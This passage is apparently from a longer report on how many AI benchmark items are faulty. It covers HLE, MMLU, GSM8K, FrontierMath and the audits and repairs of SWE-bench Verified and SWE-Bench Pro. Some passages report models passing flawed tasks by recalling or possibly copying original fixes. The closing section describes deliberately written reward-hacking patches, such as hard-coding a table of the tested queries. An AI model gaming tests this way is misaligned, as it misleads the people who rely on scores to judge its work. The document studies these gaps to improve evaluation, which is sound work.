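The 86 faulty questions amount to 43% of HLE's text-only physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a separate close check of 99 HLE physics questions, of which 16 (16%) had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The first rate is higher partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. The check of 99 covered only questions that needed several steps of physical reasoning and had no multiple-choice options.

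The review process may also have contributed, because the PhD students saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which could have made them more likely to blame the question. Two students independently reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on the cause of the failure in 24. A third review settled each of those cases.

### MMLU and cleaned mathematics sets

Older and easier exams also contain errors. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law, was a standard measure of language models for several years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, based on MMLU-Redux, a sample of questions from across the subjects that human annotators re-checked.

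Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, more than 57% of the examined questions had an error. About 30% had a wrong answer key and 15% were unclear. The annotators' agreement on virology, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Careful reviewers therefore did not always agree on which questions were faulty, even though the questions were multiple-choice.

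An error rate of 6.5% matters little when a model scores 50%, but a great deal when it scores near the top. If a model scoring 90% failed every flawed question, those questions would account for almost two-thirds of its failures.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a cleaning of 15 benchmarks, including several mathematics sets, on which models already scored very high. On most of the 15, more than half of the models' remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, had such errors. One of them starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. In a problem from another set, SVAMP, the text gives the number of bags of cookies as 14, the question is how many bags there are, and the answer key says 2.

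The 5% is compatible with the much higher rate in the earlier check of GSM8K's first 100 questions, because that check also counted the automatic grader's mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many GSM8K answer keys wrongly treat percentage change as linear. By that reasoning, a $100 machine that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $80 after two years instead of $81.

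*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites an AI-assisted review from May 2026 that flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of 350 advanced mathematics problems. By June, human reviewers had checked the problems and found errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12. Even if all its flags were correct, the AI-assisted review missed about 30 of the 147 faulty problems, or a fifth, unless the human reviewers also counted less serious errors.

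In another case, AI audits caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that researchers had translated by hand into a language a computer can check. Other people had already reviewed the translations. The team then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and checked the results by hand. The audits found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50 theorems. In seven more, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

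### What made the difference

None of these teams varied time, expertise, information and coverage separately, but the cases give some indication of how much each mattered. Coverage explains little of the change on HLE, since the original reviewers had looked at every question. Several of the HLE audits were narrower than that first review, because they covered one subject or only the questions a model had failed. On ImageNet, by contrast, most of the newly found errors were in images that nobody had re-checked.

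More time would help reviewers check long derivations, where five minutes may not be enough to follow each step. But a reviewer could have rejected the answer key of −√2 in under a minute by noticing the sign. In that case, the five-minute rule may instead have done harm by leading reviewers to treat the answer as someone else's responsibility.

Expertise probably made the largest difference in physics. Most HLE-Verified reviewers were researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, but they left many physics questions uncertain. Ansari and colleagues let reviewers choose their area and skip questions outside it, and those reviewers reached a verdict on all 98 questions. However, the review form offered only three possible causes of failure and no "uncertain" option, which explains some of that decisiveness.

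In biology and chemistry, information seems to have mattered most. Many of these questions depend on a published fact that a reviewer cannot work out by reasoning. Even with an afternoon to review the ampule question, a pharmacist who did not check the Pharmacopeia could still accept its answer key. A search engine is not enough either, because the misleading slide is easier to find than the standard.

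## SWE-bench: the 2024 human screening and the 2026 re-audit

Hidden tests, like answer keys, can be wrong. To find a test that would reject a correct fix, a reviewer has to read the issue text alongside the tests and imagine what other fixes a competent programmer might write.

In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to screen tasks from SWE-bench. It kept 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. In 2026 OpenAI had engineers re-audit 138 of the 500, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. The 2024 screening had probably still caught the great majority of the flawed tasks.

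### Three developers per task

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act autonomously, as part of its system for monitoring dangerous capabilities. Impossible tasks would have made the models look weaker than they were, so OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the original 2,294. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care and used them to test applicants. The developers did not have to know a project beforehand, but they had time to study its code.

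Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, each developer rated the issue text and the hidden tests on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Severity | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution must do | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with no clear picture of success | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
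| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

The developers had to explain each rating in writing and estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make the fix. They could also flag any other major problem. They judged the issue text alone, without the linked pages or the discussion below it, because an AI model would be given nothing else. But they were told to open the original pull request first, so they already knew the solution when they rated the text, which may have made it harder to notice if something essential was missing.

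Three developers reviewed each task separately, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. It therefore removed a task if any developer rated it 2 or 3 or flagged another major problem.

The screening was slow for a benchmark check. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SPICE* that it took about 2,265 engineer hours, or 80 minutes per task and about 27 minutes per review. By comparison, the first reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent three to five minutes on each question.

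### A warning message nobody could guess

OpenAI's main example of an unfair test comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the code for `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into numbers, ignored a setting called `copy`. The user pointed to the relevant line and asked, in effect, whether this was a mistake.

The most obvious response is to make the setting work. A programmer could also delete it, since nobody can have been relying on something that does nothing. After discussing it in the pull request, the maintainers decided to keep the setting for the time being and warn users that it would be removed.

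The hidden test calls the tool with `copy=True` and passes only if the program issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature is due to be removed. The warning must include text that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and names the version that will drop the setting. A model fails if it makes the setting work, or if it correctly guesses that the maintainers chose to deprecate the setting but words the warning differently.

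The annotation instructions use this task as an example of a severe flaw, with a score of 2 for the issue text and 3 for the tests. They also tell developers to look for functions, variable names and error messages that appear in the reference patch but not in the issue, so the developers knew about this type of flaw before they started.

### More than two-thirds of the tasks removed

At least one developer gave a severe rating to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Many tasks had both problems. These ratings and other major problems led to the removal of 68.3% of the sample, about 1,160 tasks, leaving about 539. All the sampled tasks had passed automatic checks by SWE-bench's builders, which show that the reference patch passes the tests but not that other correct solutions would.

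Some of the removed tasks were probably sound, because the developers often disagreed. Oliva and colleagues measured the developers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was a little over 0.2 for the issue texts and 0.41 for the tests, but researchers usually want at least 0.67 before relying on such labels.

More training might not have helped much. Oliva and colleagues tried the same rubric on 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with seven reviewers who had research training in software engineering and at least three years of professional experience. The reviewers practiced for a week and met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. They spent 20 to 40 minutes on each task, plus up to two hours getting used to each new project. Their agreement never reached 0.67 in any of the seven weeks. Their agreement on the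 tests fell to the level of chance in one week, when they were working on a project whose subject they did not know well.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives another indication of how often OpenAI's developers disagreed. To get reliable labels, its researchers kept only the tasks on which all the annotators had agreed, then removed typical mistakes by hand. This left 1,076 of the 1,699 tasks (about 63%) for judging issue texts and 833 (about 49%) for judging tests.

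When reviewers disagree this often, the single-flag rule catches most flaws but also removes many sound tasks. Suppose three developers judge independently, each with a 60% chance of noticing a real flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task. All three would miss a flaw only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but at least one would flag a sound task 27% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was "likely to be overzealous" and accepted the loss to gain confidence in the remaining tasks.

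OpenAI built the final set of 500 by including as many of the surviving tasks rated at more than an hour of work as it could, then choosing the rest at random from the shorter tasks.

### What GPT-4o's higher score shows

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, the best open-source scaffold at the time. The score more than doubled, perhaps because OpenAI had removed impossible tasks, or merely because it had removed hard but solvable ones.

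OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated working time to test whether the average was higher on Verified only because it contained more easy tasks. If so, scores within each band would stay the same, as they roughly do on SWE-bench Lite, an older subset that its makers deliberately made easier. On Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

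The screening removed long tasks more often than short ones. In the random sample, 22.2% of tasks, or about 377, would take more than an hour. Although OpenAI kept as many of these as possible, Verified has only 45, or about 12% of them, compared with about 37% of the short tasks. Long tasks have more details that the tests can check incorrectly and more that a reviewer can object to.

This shift explains only a small part of GPT-4o's gain. The share of tasks taking under an hour rose from 78% to 91%. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, the change in the mix would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%.

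The comparison within bands is still inconclusive. The bands depend on the developers' time estimates, which can be far off. Brand and Denain describe a small trial by METR in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks that were supposed to take less than 15. The screening may also have kept the easier tasks within each band. OpenAI also released a more reliable grading program with the new set, and this program may have prevented some failures caused by the software environment.

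The two scores also give a rough estimate of how many sound tasks the filter removed. If GPT-4o could solve 16% of all 1,699 tasks and 33.2% of the 539 that were kept, it could solve about 93 of the 1,160 removed tasks, or 8%. If flawed tasks are impossible and the sound tasks among those removed were as easy as the kept ones, then about 280 of the removed tasks, or 24%, were sound. The true share could be higher, because the removed tasks included most of the long ones, which GPT-4o would often have failed even if they were sound. It could also be lower, because a model can sometimes pass a flawed task.

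### At least six engineers per task

By early 2026, the best published score on Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a re-audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI ran o3, one of its 2025 reasoning models, on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers then independently reviewed each of these tasks. When one of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

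| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check functions the issue never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious problem | 56 | 40.6% |

The 82 flawed tasks make up 59.4% of those audited. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later also audited.

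One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes that state what type of value a variable should hold. The user gave a three-line example and described what the diagram should show.

The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue does not mention that name, and a correct fix does not need it. But the hidden test file begins by importing `get_annotation`. If the function does not exist, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the grader rejects the fix without checking any diagram.

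A task from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by p counts. A user reported that the function missed the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other reported problems and made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all these changes, but the AI receives only the report about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two problems.

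### Why the first reviewers missed these flaws

The first reviewers had the information they needed to find both flaws. Their instructions described almost exactly the pylint problem, a test that relies on a function introduced in the reference patch. They also had the SymPy pull request open, and its opening lines list the three issues it fixes. Yet none of the three developers assigned to each task gave it a severe rating. We can infer this because OpenAI removed any task that received one, and both tasks stayed in.

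Access to the models' solutions probably gave the later reviewers a great advantage. In the Latent Space interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins recalls that the engineers could compare these solutions with the original ones, and says that a flaw is much easier to find next to a strong agent's best attempt than in the abstract. In 2024, a reviewer of the pylint task had to imagine a correct fix that did not use the name `get_annotation`. A reviewer with a failed attempt at hand can see a reasonable patch and an import error, and only has to decide whether the patch deserved to fail. Few good attempts were available in 2024, because the best agents solved only about a fifth of SWE-bench.

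The number of reviewers also doubled, and a report from one of them was enough to start a further check. If each engineer has a 60% chance of noticing a flaw, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them miss it falls from 6.4% with three reviewers to 0.4% with six. Mia Glaese, who worked on both rounds, says in the interview that three reviews were necessary and that "maybe we should have done more". OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the number of reviewers, time and access to attempts.

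The first reviewers may have judged some of the 82 tasks correctly by the 2024 rule. That rule kept tasks with a severity of 1, whose tests may reject an unusual but correct solution. If a stronger model later wrote such a solution, an engineer could reasonably call the test too narrow.

### Flawed tasks that models still pass

A flawed task is unfair, but a model can pass it if it happens to make the choices the tests require. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 on average.

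Models sometimes passed such tasks by recalling solutions they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the tests required but the issue text did not specify.

The flaws make high scores hard to interpret. A model at 80.9% passes about 404 of the 500 tasks. Its success rate on the 418 tasks without flaws could be anywhere from 77%, if it passes all 82 flawed tasks, to 97%, if it fails them all. A lead of one or two points over another model could therefore come entirely from the flawed tasks. Glaese said that the benchmark had started to measure an agent's ability to guess the name of a function.

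### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months before OpenAI's re-audit, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 30 faulty tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. They then assumed that tasks solved by only one or two of the five submissions were faulty at the same rate, which brought the total to 10%.

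OpenAI's 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the top of that range. Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as faulty to get an upper limit, so a more lenient standard at Epoch doesn't explain the difference. For example, they called one task invalid because the issue reported a problem with negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes.

Sampling error explains at most part of the difference. Epoch's sample had 14 invalid tasks out of 40, so the true rate among the unsolved tasks could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, still below the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit. Epoch's rate should have been higher than OpenAI's, because every top submission had failed the tasks it sampled from, while o3 had solved some of OpenAI's 138 tasks in at least a few runs. More likely, OpenAI's engineers noticed flaws that Epoch's smaller review had missed, since at least six of them examined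 each task and a second team followed up their reports.

Epoch's 10% estimate also assumed that tasks solved by three or more of the five submissions had no faults. OpenAI did not check the tasks that o3 solved reliably either, but it did not assume they were free of faults.

Epoch AI still quotes the 5% to 10% figure on its page for the benchmark, which now carries the label "Flawed". It leaves 16 of the 500 tasks out of its own evaluations because they do not run reliably on its computers, for example when a test needs internet access. This problem is separate from unfair tests, and at least 11 of the 16 tasks are solvable in another set-up.

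### How a 7% miss rate left one task in six flawed

The re-audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks that had passed the 2024 screening and found 82 of them flawed. The screening's residual error rate was therefore at least 16.4%, and it could be higher because nobody re-audited the other 362 tasks.

Calculating the miss rate also requires knowing how many flawed tasks the screening caught. About 539 tasks passed the screening, and OpenAI used 500 of them. If the 39 unused tasks had flaws at the same rate as those 500, about 88 flawed tasks passed. If all 1,160 tasks that the screening removed were flawed, the original set contained about 1,248 flawed tasks, and the screening missed about 7% of them.

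That calculation favours the screening, because OpenAI thought the screening had removed too many tasks. Each sound task among the 1,160 removed lowers the number of flaws the screening caught and so raises its miss rate.

| Share of removals that were right | Flawed tasks caught | Flawed tasks missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,160 | 88 | 7% |
| 76% (the rough estimate from GPT-4o's scores) | 882 | 88 | 9% |
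| 50% | 580 | 88 | 13% |
| 25% | 290 | 88 | 23% |

Even by the figures in the last row, the screening caught more than three-quarters of the flawed tasks. By comparison, the first check of ImageNet missed about 71% of the images with label problems, mostly because nobody had looked at them.

The residual rate is high because so many of SWE-bench's original tasks were flawed. If every removal was right, 73% of the 1,699 tasks were flawed, so missing even 7% of those left many in the set. If only 10% (170 tasks) had been flawed, a screening with the same miss rate would have left 12 flawed tasks, less than 1% of the more than 1,500 survivors.

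The single-flag rule catches more flaws than a majority vote would, but it also removes sound tasks, which raises the residual rate further. If about 280 sound tasks had stayed in, the same 88 flawed tasks would have made up about 11% of 819 tasks instead of 16% of 539.

### What an audit of failures cannot find

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them. Choosing tasks this way is efficient for finding false fails, since a test that rejects correct work will produce many failures. It cannot find false passes, because the weaker a task's tests are, the less often o3 fails them and the less likely the task is to be audited. If the tests accept almost any change to the right file, o3 passes in all 64 runs and the task never enters the audit.

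The 2024 screening was not much better suited to finding weak tests, meaning ones that accept bad solutions. Its question about the tests, headed "False Negatives", asked only whether they would reject good solutions. A developer who noticed that a bad solution could pass had to report it under other issues. Neither round therefore gives an estimate of how many bad solutions passed.

Other researchers have found many such passes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for Verified and ran them on the 30 best submissions. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of those rejections may be false fails. Somebody has to read a passing patch to judge it properly, as project maintainers later did for several hundred.

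The selection can also miss false fails. If o3 usually made the choice that an unfair test required, it solved the task consistently, so the engineers never saw it. A different model might fail the same task with an equally good fix.

Aggarwal and Hu avoided this gap by screening all 500 tasks with two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read only the issue text and the tests. It listed what the tests required, marked what the issue left open, and described a reasonable fix that would fail the tests. Both models rated 117 tasks (23%) as unfair, which was the condition for counting them, and 39 of those had the most serious rating.

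In one of the flagged tasks, a date-picking form in Django, a framework for building websites, crashed when someone submitted an enormous number as the year. According to the issue, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, therefore fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges' accuracy on tasks that people had already labelled. The judges flagged 65 of 67 SWE-bench tasks that all three of OpenAI's developers had called unfair, and 4 of 94 that seemed fine from both the annotators' labels and the top submissions' results. Correcting the 117 flags for these error rates gives just over 100 unfair tasks, about 21% of the benchmark, and would raise the lowest estimate of the 2024 miss rate from 7% to about 9%. However, the labelled tasks were clear cases, and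 the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by loosening the unfair requirements and regrading 2,186 patches that the original tests had rejected. 61% of these passed, though some may still be wrong, because a looser test can accept incorrect patches. When they applied the same loosening to tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed. If all the newly accepted patches counted, each of the 30 best submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

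Most of the tasks the judges flagged were ones OpenAI had reviewed. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Choosing tasks that models had failed was therefore a good way to find unfair tests. But correcting only the false fails can only raise a model's score. The false passes, which would lower the score if corrected, are among the tasks the engineers did not review.

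## SWE-Bench Pro: successive audits of the same tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's public tasks were broken. Other researchers have checked the same 731 tasks with AI judges, newly written tests and hundreds of hours of engineers' time, and two teams have released repaired versions. Estimates of the share of flawed tasks range from 27% to 66%, mostly because the auditors counted different things. Even after the most extensive repair, at least 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch.

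### Tasks with longer instructions

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be a harder benchmark that resembles complex work at a large company. As in SWE-bench, the tasks and hidden tests come from real software changes. The public tasks cover 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript.

The instructions are longer because SWE-Bench Pro adds a human-written list of requirements and a description of any new functions. In principle, this prevents failures like the unguessable function name in the pylint task. But the writers have to judge how much to reveal. If they leave out a detail that the tests check, correct patches fail. If they copy too much from the reference patch, they give away the solution and may list details that no test checks.

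### Two early checks

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, one person published an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, made with help from Anthropic's Claude, and urged people not to switch. In the audit, many tests barely checked the requested feature, and many requirement lists went far beyond what the tests needed. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature.

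Another task has a test that only a wrong answer can pass. The project flipt once had a bug that made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is true, but the test requires false because the benchmark uses a copy from before the project fixed the bug, so an AI that correctly follows the instructions fails.

In May 2026, a startup called Datacurve checked the verdicts on individual attempts. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each, for about 900 attempts. An AI judge then decided whether each patch really solved the problem, and it disagreed with the benchmark's tests on about 32% of attempts. False passes came to 8.5% and false fails to 24%. These are evidently shares of all attempts, since they add up to roughly the total disagreement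 rate. If the judge was always right, correcting both kinds of error would raise the average score by about 15 points.

The result is less precise than one from 900 separate tasks would be. Each task was attempted 30 times, so eight thoroughly unfair tasks could account for all the false fails. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault, since it published the check alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. The same judge found only 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails on DeepSWE.

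### OpenAI's filter and two parallel reviews

OpenAI audited the tasks rather than attempts at them. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, notes that the best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first checked every task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

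In one review, AI agents investigated each task using the project's code and a working copy of its software environment. They could run tests, study how models had failed, and look for conventions in nearby code that would resolve an apparent gap in the instructions. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

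In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task after training on the types of flaw and on borderline cases. They formed their own view from the instructions, tests and reference patch before consulting the filter's analysis or the transcript. They gave each task a label and a severity rating, and referred disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

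The engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the agents among the same 286. Most of the difference seems to come from tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1%, or 30 tasks, for the agents. The agents may have been at a disadvantage because they studied how models failed, which reveals little about weak tests.

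It is unclear where the engineers drew the line between broken and acceptable. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet OpenAI counts only 249 as broken and does not explain the other 37. Those tasks may have had low severity ratings, or the reviewers may have disagreed about them.

Models also pass many of the broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests could explain at most 69 of those passes. On the other 36 or more, the model must have met requirements that the engineers considered unfair or misleading, whether by luck, by recalling the original fix, or by copying it from somewhere it should not have had access to.

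### The tasks that OpenAI's filter cleared

Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Both percentages are the number of broken tasks found among the 286 flagged tasks, divided by all 731 tasks. This treats every unflagged task as sound, so the true rate is higher if the filter missed any broken ones.

On ImageNet, experts found label problems in 16% of the images that a filter had cleared. If 16% of the 445 unflagged tasks were also broken, that would add 71 tasks and raise the total from 34% to 44%. OpenAI could have measured the actual rate by giving its engineers a random sample of unflagged tasks, as Northcutt and colleagues did with images.

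Aggarwal and Hu later applied their two AI judges to all 731 tasks, looking only for tests that would reject a reasonable fix. Both judges flagged 258 tasks (35%), compared with 23% of SWE-bench Verified. Both gave 115 of the 258 the worst rating, which means the tests check how the programmer wrote the fix rather than whether it works. The longer instructions were meant to keep tests from rejecting reasonable fixes, but they had not solved the problem.

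The true share of tasks with overly strict tests could be higher or lower than 35%. The judges caught 57 of 75 tasks that another team had repaired for this flaw, missing 24%. Nobody knows how often they wrongly flag a sound SWE-Bench Pro task, because there is no set of tasks known to be fine. If they do so 4% of the time, as on SWE-bench Verified, about 43% of the tasks have overly strict tests; at 15%, about 33% do. Either way, this one type of flaw is about as common as all of OpenAI's types together. Aggarwal and Hu may also have had a lower threshold than OpenAI, since they flag a test that requires one of several valid error messages, even if most programmers would choose that one.

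*SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes another AI review of all the tasks, and people then checked the results. The AI scored each task's tests from 0 to 100 based on how strong their checks were, how relevant they were to the reported issue, and how well they allowed for other correct fixes. 461 tasks reached the cut-off of 80 and 270 (37%) fell short. This percentage depends on the cut-off, which the researchers chose to get reliable tests for a different benchmark, so it is not an estimate of how many tasks are broken.

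### New tests for patches that had passed

The reviews of strict tests don't measure how many wrong patches the benchmark accepts. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol attempt each public task twice, and it passed in 751 of 1,462 attempts (51.4%). For each passing patch, an AI agent listed the requirements in the instructions and wrote new tests for any that the patch seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the reference patch passed it, GPT-5.6-Sol's patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the tested behaviour.

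The new tests refuted 219 of the 751 passes (29.2%), and the model's score fell to 36.4%. The refutation rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the same method and model.

Part of that gap may come from the long requirement lists. A patch that ignores a minor requirement can pass all the original tests and work well enough in practice while still violating the stated requirements. The shorter issue texts in SWE-bench Verified give a patch fewer requirements to violate. Some of the 29% of passing patches that were refuted may therefore still be useful to the projects.

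The refuted passes make up 15% of all attempts, nearly twice Datacurve's 8.5%. The models were different, and Yao and colleagues checked more thoroughly, since their agents wrote and ran tests while Datacurve's judge assessed the patch. Yao and colleagues also refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, where Datacurve's judge found almost no false passes, which casts doubt on how well that judge detects them.

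### Two repaired versions

The first repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, appeared in September 2026. Its makers started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems, including some reported in outside audits such as OpenAI's, and corrected 102 of them. Aggarwal and Hu report that 75 of the corrections dealt with overly narrow tests, which required a particular wording, data type or order that the instructions didn't specify. The makers checked their corrections by having models attempt the repaired tasks.

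Starting an audit from user reports takes little effort, but it finds only the flaws that somebody noticed and reported. Users have a reason to complain when their correct patch fails, but they may never notice when a wrong one passes. This may help explain why three-quarters of the corrections concerned tests that were too narrow.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) followed in October. It describes a repair by Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, and Reflection AI. The two companies went through all 731 tasks in several rounds. An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches until about 700 of the full set passed the audit.

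Two more AI audits then looked for remaining problems. The first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed the results. It flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and an AI judge decided whether the model or the task was at fault for each failure. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had not. Together, the two audits flagged 200 tasks, a separate count from OpenAI's 200.

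One of the flaws came from vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses and can list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions told agents to use an application's folder name if they could find no other name. For "Sample.app", two of the agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes ".app". The repaired instructions mention this step, and with them every agent solved the task, which none had solved before.

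Twenty-three professional engineers checked all the flags in 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They recorded whether each claim was true and pointed to the line that proved it. The flag was wrong on 45 tasks. The most common error was flagging instructions for giving away the solution when they did not.

The engineers could add missing behaviour to the instructions, but they did not change the tests to match the instructions. If the tests were at fault, they usually set the task aside. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then tried to solve each repaired task from the new instructions alone. The repair went into the new version only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a reviewer whether the instructions look complete, because a missing detail will probably make the second engineer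 fail.

A final review then covered the whole set and led to changes in another 340 tasks. In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
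| Grading program or software environment at fault | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate. But just over half of them had problems with the grading program or environment, a category OpenAI did not list. For instance, some grading scripts ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests mattered, so an unrelated crash could fail a correct patch. The categories that resemble OpenAI's (unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests) together cover 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, slightly below the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent route.

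The final review also gives a rough measure of what the two AI audits missed. Of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements, 25 came from flags that the engineers had confirmed and 94 from the final review. Even if all 22 tasks discarded for the same reason are counted as found by the AI audits, the audits identified only 47 of 141 cases and missed about two-thirds. Many of the 94 repairs are short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, and a reviewer deciding whether a whole task was "broken" might not have flagged some of these omissions.

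After the repair, the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one system solved each task, so no test in V2 is impossible to pass. The rise from about 80% does not measure the effect of the repairs alone, because the models were newer and the most troublesome tasks had been removed. A high score also does not rule out tests weak enough to accept incorrect solutions.

### Wrong patches that pass after the repair

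Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests in 100 of the 642 tasks in V2, spread across the projects. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a patch for each task that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model made one attempt with only the information an AI normally gets and another with the hidden tests in view.

Because a patch that passes a task's tests might be correct, Rajan counted it as a hack only if it also failed an additional test that the reference patch passed, with both run in the task's own software environment. By this standard, the tests for 23 of the 100 tasks accepted a wrong patch. In one case of special-casing, a patch that was supposed to rewrite search queries contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a patch that was supposed to add a security option to block dangerous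 arguments blocked only the two used in the tests.

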